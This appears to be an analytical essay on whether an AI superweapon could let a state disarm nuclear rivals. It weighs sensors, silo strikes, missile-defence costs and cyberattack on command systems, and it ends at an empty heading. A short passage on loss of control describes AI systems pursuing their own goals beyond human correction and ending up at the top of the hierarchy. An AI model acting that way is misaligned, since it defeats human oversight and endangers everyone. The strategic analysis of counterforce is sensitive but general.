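# What would happen after a state built a decisive AI superweapon

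## What a decisive AI capability is and how predictions about it are built

A decisive AI capability is an AI system, or a weapon made possible by AI, that lets one state defeat or coerce all its rivals with losses it is willing to accept. Some writers call it an AI superweapon. It could be a single device, such as a missile shield that stops nearly all incoming missiles, or a research lead large enough to yield many new weapons at once. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that any state has one. Every prediction about the aftermath is therefore conditional on a state building one, and analysts often mean different things by "decisive".

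Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls superintelligence only a theoretical possibility for now, and forecasts of its arrival differ widely. It matters here because it could speed up all later military invention, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out. But a decisive capability might not require superintelligence. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) imagines a state in the mid-2030s preparing to disarm a nuclear power with AI that automates most programming and routine office work and need not be superintelligent.

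The state that has the decisive capability, or is about to have it, is the *holder*. A nuclear-armed state that lacks it is a *rival*.

### Deterrence, second strike and stability

Deterrence means stopping an opponent from acting by threatening harm greater than whatever the act would gain. Nuclear weapons let weak states make such threats. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, so the relative size of the armies no longer determines who can conquer whom, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Nuclear weapons would likewise protect a state that had fallen far behind in AI. In a podcast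 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states that want to impose their preferences on less advanced ones.

A threat of nuclear retaliation works only if the forces behind it can survive an attack. Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, said in an interview with Rodriguez that this capability makes a first strike suicidal. When both sides have it, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. A disarming first strike, also called a counterforce strike, is an attempt to escape that situation by destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

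States guard against this by spreading their weapons across platforms with different weaknesses. Missile silos are in known locations, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and the missiles inside are usually ready to launch. Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry missiles, stay in garrisons in peacetime and disperse when tension rises. Submarines at sea are the hardest to find, but most states keep only a fraction of theirs on patrol.

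The high cost of missile defense also protects a state's second strike. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. A state that wants to stop its rival's missiles then pays ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends, and loses the arms race. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defending state would pay only ten cents for every dollar its rival spends.

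*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) treats strategic stability as, above all, a condition in which no state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen under this condition, but only if a government deliberately goes to war over a core interest. Stability depends heavily on states' confidence that they could retaliate after a first strike, because confident states have less reason to take risks such as automating their early warning. Horowitz was writing about AI built for specific tasks, and concedes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. Applying the argument to a decisive capability is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, since a weapon that might disarm a rival would undermine the rival's confidence that it could retaliate.

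A state may feel pressure to launch a *preemptive* attack because it thinks an enemy is about to strike, or an earlier, *preventive* attack because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it could mature. Preventive attacks often result from a *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Even if a state with the superweapon sincerely promised to leave its rival alone, the rival would have to consider what could enforce that promise two years later. Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the people in office, or their aims, may have changed by then.

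### Competing definitions of "decisive"

The best-known term for such a capability is *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and domination may require far more than the power to destroy.

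Even a real case, the American atomic monopoly of 1945, is hard to classify as decisive or not. Participants argued over it in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. They disagreed mostly about how much damage the Soviet Union could absorb, which cannot be determined from the attacker's weapons alone.

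Later writers kept Bostrom's term but defined it differently. Patell and Guest require that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale requires only that the holder can knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return, and the advantage need not last. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term to mean a position of unrivaled dominance. It treats the size of the gap between two states as more important than the date on which either reaches superintelligence, so getting there a week early would not automatically bring supremacy.

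Hendrycks and colleagues divide decisive AI capabilities into two kinds, and this division is the most useful one for prediction. *Subnuclear dominance* lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent survives. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, and new generations of drones. A *strategic monopoly* upends the nuclear balance and lets its holder decide the fate of rivals. It might come from sensors that reveal every submarine, or from a missile defence that eliminates the other side's ability to strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

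RAND, an American research organisation, contributed the phrase "wonder weapon". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on earlier work with Joel Predd, gave it first place in a list of five:

- *Wonder weapons.* A decisive weapon emerges suddenly and gives the first state to have it a significant advantage.
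- *Systemic shifts.* Armed forces adopt AGI at scale and upset military balances, for example between those who hide and those who seek. Adopting the technology well may matter more than inventing it first.
- *Empowered nonexperts.* AGI coaches people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- *Artificial entities.* AGI acts as an independent player in world affairs, in the extreme case beyond human control.
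- *Instability.* The race for AGI raises the risk of war, partly through what states believe about each other's progress.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in cyberspace. The phrase echoes the "splendid first strike" of nuclear strategy, but the example does not consider the victim's missiles, so a weapon could meet Mitre's description without giving its owner anything close to a strategic monopoly.

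| Source and term | What the holder must be able to do | Must the rival's nuclear deterrent fail? | Must the advantage last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as given by EA Forum: decisive strategic advantage | Dominate the whole world | In practice, yes | Perhaps, if domination requires safety from future attack |
| Patell and Guest: decisive strategic advantage | Secure its preferred outcomes in every field of power | Yes | Yes, indefinitely |
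| Pimpale: decisive strategic advantage | Disable all rival arsenals without unacceptable damage | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: strategic monopoly | Decide the fate of its rivals | Yes | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: subnuclear dominance | Subdue adversaries below the nuclear level | No | Not specified |
| Mitre: wonder weapon | Gain a significant advantage by moving first | No | No |

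Suppose an AI system shuts down a rival's power grid, ports and military networks in one night, but the rival's submarines can still fire. Mitre could call this a wonder weapon, and Hendrycks and colleagues could call it subnuclear dominance. By Pimpale's test, it confers no decisive advantage. The three could agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about whether AI had produced a decisive weapon.

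Similarly, much of Fearon's argument is compatible with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s account of the lower tier, and their dispute is about the upper one. Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution, meaning the mutual vulnerability of cities to nuclear attack. To undo it, a state would need either a successful disarming strike or a close-to-perfect defence. He grants that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might take marginal territory. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction that a weaker side can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A holder with subnuclear dominance could therefore win the conventional battles and still be outbid over something its rival cared about more.

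The term "AI" also causes confusion. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and doubts that anyone can usefully define something that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. He would rather start with what such a system could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict the result of a coin tossed in private. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points seem right. Listing limits is a sensible way to start, but a limit set by physics is firmer than one that holds only because nobody has thought of a way around it.

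### Four questions behind every prediction

However an analyst defines the capability, a prediction about its consequences needs answers to four questions:

1. Can the capability disarm a nuclear power?
2. How long does the holder's lead last?
3. What do rivals do before the capability is ready?
4. What does the holder do once it has it?

The claim that the first state to build superintelligence will rule the world assumes that the capability defeats nuclear deterrence, that the lead lasts long enough to use, that rivals fail to stop the project, and that the holder wants to rule. It also assumes that the holder remains in charge of its own AI. In a *loss of control*, AI systems pursue goals of their own and humans can no longer correct or stop them. As Rendall and colleagues put it, the AI might then itself end up at the top of the hierarchy, and predictions about the holder's intentions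 would be irrelevant.

Defining a decisive advantage as one that lasts indefinitely settles the question of whether the lead would last before any evidence comes in. Patell and Guest adopt that definition but also, sensibly, consider rivals who expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary. By that definition, a temporary advantage would not be decisive.

Formal models can do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a comparison between a nuclear standoff and a race to AGI. In the nuclear case, an attacker weighs a prize worth *V*, a probability *π* that the first strike disarms the enemy, the damage *D* that follows if it does not, and a cost *I* that the attacker pays either way. Waiting is worth roughly nothing in this accounting, because it merely preserves the status quo. The attacker is therefore indifferent when

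*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, which gives *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If we leave out *I* for simplicity, the prize must be worth as much as the damage when the chance of success is 50 percent, nine times the damage at 10 percent, and one ninth of the damage at 90 percent. A secure second strike deters an attack because it pushes *π* towards zero and the required prize towards infinity.

In the race to AGI, by contrast, the loser in the model has no second strike, because a leader with AGI under its control dominates the other side absolutely. Waiting then provides no safety, and the case for moving first becomes much stronger. But this domination is an assumption of the model. A reader who agrees with Fearon about disarming strikes will reject it, and nothing in the algebra is evidence for it.

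The four answers affect one another. A long lead gives the holder more time to find submarines and build interceptors. Sabotage by a rival can shorten that lead, but a rival that expects mild treatment has less reason to attempt it. Rivals also act on what they believe, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Proof that AI could never disarm a nuclear power would therefore prevent such an attack only if the rival's leaders believed it.

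### An invented case

A simple case makes the later arguments easier to compare. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real state.

The holder is a nuclear power whose AI systems can do today what its rival's will do in a year. The rival has 300 nuclear warheads. A hundred are on missiles in silos, a hundred on mobile launchers, and a hundred on four submarines that carry 25 each. In peacetime the launchers stay in their garrisons and one submarine is at sea. In a crisis all the launchers disperse and three submarines sail.

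A strike that destroys 95 percent of the rival's warheads leaves 15, and one that destroys 99 percent leaves three. If the holder attacks in peacetime and destroys everything except the submarine on patrol, 25 warheads remain. A missile defence that stops nine in ten of those would let two or three through. In a crisis, the holder would have to find 100 warheads on the roads and 75 at sea.

Only the holder's leaders could decide whether two or three nuclear explosions on their own cities would be acceptable. Pimpale counts their willingness to lose "a city or two" among the factors that determine whether a strike succeeds. The same weapons might therefore give a strategic monopoly to a reckless government but only subnuclear dominance to a cautious one.

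The one-year lead also needs careful interpretation, because it is a lead in AI systems and not yet in weapons. As Fearon points out, a state with a brilliant weapon design would still have to manufacture the weapon and get it to trained crews, and the rival's AI would be improving in the meantime.

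## Checking whether AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces

A holder that wants a strategic monopoly has to destroy its rival's nuclear forces, paralyse them, or stop whatever they launch. Pimpale makes a detailed case that AI could allow this, and breaks a disarming strike into six requirements that the attacker must meet at the same time:

1. Suppress *launch on warning*, the practice of firing back when sensors detect an attack and before any warhead has landed.
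2. Find and sink every missile submarine.
3. Find and destroy every mobile launcher.
4. Destroy every silo.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the *nuclear taboo*, the moral and political aversion of leaders to using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks none of these requirements is physically impossible to meet. States have failed to meet them because the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors cost too much, and AI could lower that cost by doing most of the engineering. Only the United States and China could plausibly try, since the other nuclear powers lack a strong AI industry of their own.

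Pimpale thinks an attack on a rival's nuclear forces would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime. In the hypothetical case, the attacker would then have to find only the 25 warheads on the patrolling submarine, compared with 175 in a crisis.

### Warning, submarines and mobile launchers

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles before an attack can destroy them in their silos, so hitting the silos gains the attacker nothing. This requires its sensors to detect the attack, its leaders to assess it and order a launch, and its crews to fire in time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low, flat path from a submarine near the coast could reach targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about 10 minutes, by Pimpale's estimate, while leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the attack and respond.

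The hardware for this requirement already exists, so AI contributes less here than to the other requirements, except through cyberattacks that might blind or slow the rival's warning system. The hard part is keeping the preparations secret. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea, and a surprise strike on Russia would need more. Each extra submarine near Russia's coast would give Russia another chance to notice and go on alert.

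Submarines are a harder problem. Pimpale suggests searching for them with two kinds of satellite. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, can sometimes detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Both can locate a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow each one until the strike.

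Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he doubts such a system would track submarines reliably, because it would have to search tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, which leaves sound as the main long-range signal, and the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Most underwater drones can't operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Some submarines carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. He cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

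A fleet of missile submarines can be much more exposed than most people assume. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief from International Security. The Soviet boats were noisy, and they had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts this history but adds that the US advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

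AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and military parades in Beijing provide pictures for training image-recognition software. Even an approximate position would help. Winter-Levy explains that in most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

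A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within roughly 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, so an attacker would have to search about 310 square kilometres. The area is four times as large after 20 minutes, or if the launcher drives twice as fast, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the useful countermeasures. Others are netting over roads, tunnels, dummy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Pimpale agrees that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

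### Silos and expected deaths

Silos cannot move, so their protection has always come from thick concrete and the attacker's poor aim. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better aim has already removed most of that protection, without advanced AI. They estimate that a US land-based missile's chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch rose from about 54 percent in 1985 to more than 74 percent in 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. Their policy brief gives about 90 percent for the same weapon, probably because they assumed a more reliable missile. The 80 percent figure fits a missile that works 80 percent of the time, and they think modern missiles work more than 90 percent of the time.

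Firing more than two warheads at each silo used to help very little because the earlier explosions could destroy the later warheads, a problem strategists call *fratricide*. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion damages the next warhead. But within six to eight seconds, an explosion near the ground raises a dust cloud that can destroy other warheads for the next 20 minutes or so. Better accuracy eases the problem because the harmful dust comes from near misses. A warhead that hits has already destroyed the silo, and a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust over the target.

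In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two warheads per target leaves 42 of 200 silos standing. An attack with 2017 weapons should leave none if the attacker can quickly replace missiles that fail in flight or sends a third warhead to each silo.

The figure of "none" is a rounded average. If three warheads are aimed at each silo and each has a 90 percent chance of success, one silo in 1,000 survives on average, and across 200 silos the chance that at least one survives is about 18 percent. Lieber and Press stress that these are outputs of a model. They left out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility of launch on warning, which could empty the silos before any warheads landed.

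Accuracy also affects how many people a strike would kill, and so how strongly the taboo would restrain a leader. A large warhead that explodes low enough to crush a silo also sucks up debris from the ground, which creates heavy fallout. A very small warhead has to explode closer to the silo, which takes better aim, but its fireball is so much smaller that it can still draw up little debris. For a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, the largest warhead that could crush it with little fallout is about 0.35 kilotons, compared with roughly 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb. A 0.3-kiloton weapon would need an accuracy of 10 to 15 metres.

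Lieber and Press used US Defense Department software to simulate high-yield and low-yield nuclear attacks on five notional sites in North Korea. In the high-yield simulation, ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. In the low-yield simulation, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs caused deaths comparable to those from conventional operations, as long as the sites were outside cities.

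Pimpale draws on this work to suggest that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people where older weapons would have killed millions, and notes that states have been willing to start wars on that scale. But five sites in North Korea are weak evidence for such an estimate. A strike on Russia would be much larger. According to Pimpale, Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for one used 2,890 warheads against 799 aim points.

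Killing few people also conflicts with striking fast. The small weapons in the simulation were bombs dropped from aircraft, which cannot reach silos deep inside a defended country in ten minutes. Missiles accurate to a few metres would solve that problem for silos, but they would not help much against a launcher somewhere in 310 square kilometres of countryside unless satellites could track it until impact. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, also concede that jamming, air defences and bad weather can all reduce accuracy in a real war, and a tiny warhead leaves little room for such errors.

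### How many warheads would get through

Suppose the holder's strike destroys each of the rival's 300 warheads with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, 300 × 0.05 = 15 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million.

If a missile defence also stops 90 percent of the surviving warheads, each of the original 300 has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 chance of getting through. On average 1.5 arrive, and the chance that none does is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. That is about a million times higher than without the defence, but the holder still has about a 78 percent chance of losing at least one target.

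| Warheads destroyed by the strike | Survivors stopped by the defence | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 15 | 2 in 10 million |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A leader who wanted to be 99 percent sure of escaping unharmed would need each warhead to have less than about a one in 30,000 chance of getting through. Current defences fall far short of this. Pimpale puts the US stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time, but the interceptors would run out after 11 of the 15 incoming warheads, even if there were no decoys.

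Independence between warheads is a poor assumption, because many survive or are destroyed together. Each of the rival's submarines carries 25 warheads. If the rival launches on warning, all 100 silo missiles may escape before they are hit. One software fault in the holder's targeting system, or one type of decoy that fools its sensors, could make hundreds of attacks fail at once.

In an extreme case, where everything depends on surprise, the strike would destroy all 300 warheads 95 percent of the time and none of them 5 percent of the time. The average number of survivors is still 15, but the chance of complete success is now 95 percent instead of 2 in 10 million. If the strike fails, the holder faces the entire arsenal.

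A more realistic calculation includes submarines. Suppose that in a crisis the holder destroys everything on land and in port, and has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of the three submarines at sea. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. A defence that stops nine warheads in ten has only a 7 percent chance of stopping all 25 from a single submarine (0.9²⁵). The risk that at least one warhead arrives is therefore about 13 percent, and each submarine that escapes lands two or three on average. This calculation still assumes that the sinkings and interceptions are independent, but whatever hid one submarine might well hide the other two.

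### Whether AI makes the hardware cheap enough

Pimpale's plan relies heavily on missile defence, since a good enough defence would make up for an imperfect strike. The plan therefore needs AI to make interceptors cheap. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. But the example meant to show the cost-exchange ratio turning in the holder's favour assumes a hundredfold cut, from $10 million per interceptor to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile the interceptor has to stop. If the holder fired four interceptors at each missile, it would still spend four dollars for every dollar its rival spent.

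Even the tenfold cut is not adequately supported. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration take 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, such as materials, parts and technicians' wages. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, total costs would fall to between 31 and 51 percent of today's, a two- to threefold reduction. The saving would be smaller in practice, because research budgets also cover propellant, test facilities and hardware.

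Pimpale expects further savings within the direct costs. These include some engineering work, such as checking quality and planning production, and the price of a purchased part includes its maker's research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Extra paperwork and staff with security clearances also add to the cost of military products.

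These points are reasonable, but even if research and administration were free, direct costs would have to fall by 68 to 80 percent for a tenfold cut and by 97 or 98 percent for a hundredfold cut. Part of the saving might have little to do with AI. Star trackers are expensive partly because makers sell too few to spread out the cost of design and testing, and a huge order would spread that cost even without AI. A rival that mass-produced decoys would benefit in the same way.

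Still, a holder that has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles only needs an affordable defence against the rest, rather than one that could win an arms race against the whole arsenal. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, $100 billion if the unit price fell tenfold and $10 billion if it fell a hundredfold, not counting launches and replacements. For comparison, Winter-Levy mentions plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold price cut is right, a great power could probably afford the constellation.

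Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most of them are in the wrong place at any given moment. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18, a long-range missile, would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and many times that number for a modern missile that finishes its powered ascent sooner. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, and far fewer of the faster missiles. That might be enough to stop the missiles from a surviving submarine, but not those from a large silo field that had fired on warning. Each additional missile in the same salvo would require another 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million even at $100,000 apiece. A real long-range missile costs far more than Pimpale's illustrative $1 million, but the rival would probably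 still spend less than the defender.

### The case that deterrence survives

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could ever give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected forces. Such a strike would happen only once and involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker could never rehearse it realistically. An air traffic control system is also complex, but it runs every day, so its operators can find and fix faults. The attacker could test a radar or an interceptor hundreds of times and learn its average performance, but a fault shared by the whole system might show up only on the day of the attack. The submarine calculation above depends on this kind of unknown.

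Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who studied whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. Such a strike would require *sensor fusion*, which means combining readings from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that no computer, however good, could solve the fusion problem a disarming strike would pose. Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but is not sure he would call it unsolvable.

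His caution seems right. Proofs of this kind usually show that no method can solve every version of a problem quickly, but an attacker needs only a good enough answer to one version. The argument is stronger when combined with another point Fearon takes from Geist, that the defender can keep adding decoys and other deceptions. The attacker then faces a version of the problem that the defender has deliberately made hard, possibly with its own AI.

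A rival also has other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Fearon points to Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia appears to have developed partly out of concern about US missile defences. A rival could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the holder's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Andrew Lim has suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

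Some of these options would be dangerous for the state that chose them. The discovery of a single smuggled bomb could start the war it was meant to deter, and Pimpale notes that the risk of discovery grows with each bomb. But a holder that had spent heavily on missile defence would still have to consider all of these options.

Fearon thinks near-perfect defence is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably on the way to their targets. Decoys multiply the objects a defender must track. Winter-Levy adds that AI trained to tell warheads from decoys would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, and that the rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data.

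The value of a mostly successful strike is disputed. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), a written summary of the podcast interview, concludes that even a 95 percent effective first strike would change little, because the remaining 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5 percent would be about 30.

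In the interview, Winter-Levy described this as the dominant academic view and contrasted it with *damage limitation*, which has long been US government policy. Supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think a state that can limit its losses can make more credible threats. The disagreement matters little if 15 warheads survive and no defence stops them, because hardly any leader would accept that, but it matters a great deal if only one or two are likely to arrive. Better AI could move an attacker from the first situation to the second even if it never made a perfect strike possible.

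Lalwani questioned whether a president would act even if an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese weapon, since the president could not test the result beforehand. But a leader might use the capability only as a threat, and then the rival's doubts about whether it worked would matter as much as the leader's own.

### Rivals that adapt too slowly

Most of these countermeasures take time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a disarming strike would be too uncertain to attempt today, but argues that deterrence only buys time, which helps a state only if it has its own AI to use in the meantime. By this argument, China would probably remain safe because its domestic AI industry could keep improving its forces. Small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm because they have few warheads and few ways to deliver them. Russia has a large and varied arsenal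 but almost no capacity to compete in AI, and the essay expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete, leaving the state vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was.

The Soviet example fits this argument poorly, because the arsenal outlived the state and Russia still uses it to deter its enemies. Economic decline may eventually leave a state unable to maintain its submarines and warning satellites, but this would take longer than a disarming strike, and the state would still have nuclear weapons for much of its decline.

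Speed is a more serious problem. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could break out in two to five years, and that it would answer each of the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise if AI progress outpaces adaptation. He thinks the defender still has the advantage, because many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced technology, while the attacker must be nearly certain of success. Lieber and Press, who did more than most to popularise the idea that arsenals are vulnerable, also accept that many countries could make their forces much safer given enough time and motivation.

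How much warning a rival gets depends partly on what it can see. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would be hard to miss. But if the holder only became much better at analysing images and signals it already collected, Winter-Levy notes, other states might not know that anything had changed. The most worrying case would therefore be hidden progress in intelligence analysis that suddenly exposed mobile launchers and submarines. Yet in Pimpale's plan the holder also needs interceptors for any weapons it misses, and building those would give the rival years of warning. The US government estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile shield, will take three years to build, and the essay calls that generous.

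A rival that adapts quickly could keep its deterrent but make the world more dangerous. The easiest way to protect silos is to launch on warning, but warning systems are sometimes wrong. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, got a call in the middle of the night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when a second call told him it was a false alarm. Faster launchers also have more accidents, and officers who can fire on their own authority are harder to control.

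The most common error in this debate is to assume that one side's forces improve while the other's stay the same. Pimpale's cost example cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold but keeps the missile's at $1 million. If the rival's AI gave it the same savings a year or two later, the old cost ratio of ten to one would return. Fearon explicitly holds one state's forces fixed when he grants that AGI could improve the other's chances in a first strike, and he then asks how the threatened state would respond. An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake by assuming that a country will cover its roads with netting and fill its seas with decoys, but that the attacker's sensors will never get better at seeing through them.

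A useful forecast compares what both sides could do over the same period. Suppose the holder needs three years to build underwater drones that could sink each submarine at sea with 95 percent probability, and interceptors that could stop 90 percent of the warheads fired by any that escape. If the rival still keeps one submarine at sea in peacetime, and the strike destroys everything else, the chance that at least one warhead arrives is about 5 percent. If the rival uses no new technology but spends those three years training crews to keep two at sea, the chance rises to about 9 percent. To get back to 5 percent, the holder would have to halve its failure rate, sinking each submarine with about 97.5 percent probability, before the rival could keep a third at sea.

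## Checking whether AI could disable nuclear forces by cyberattack

A holder would not have to destroy its rival's missiles if it could block the order to fire them. That order travels through *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, sensors and networks that a government uses to detect an attack, choose a response and direct its forces. The talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* divides this work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the United States uses more than 150 systems for this work, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. AI would do little to endanger some of them. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, even if the attacker knows exactly where it is. In the same interview, Winter-Levy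 called hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten the rest, and the hardest to assess.

Writers often run together three claims about AI and cyberattack, although each sets the attacker a harder task than the one before:

- *Winning a cyber conflict.* The attacker damages the rival's networks and stops it from hitting back in cyberspace.
- *Blinding conventional forces.* The attacker cuts ships, aircraft and troops off from their sensors and commanders for long enough to win a battle.
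- *Stopping nuclear retaliation.* The attacker keeps every surviving nuclear weapon from firing.

The "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the Senate falls under the first claim because it would prevent retaliation only in cyberspace. Mitre adds that the strike could disrupt the military balance in key regions, which is close to the second claim.

An attacker can gain a lot from partial success at the first two. A navy that has lost contact with two thirds of its ships, for example, is in serious trouble. But if the holder in the invented case disables everything except the one submarine on patrol, it still faces that submarine's 25 warheads.

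### What the 2026 tests found

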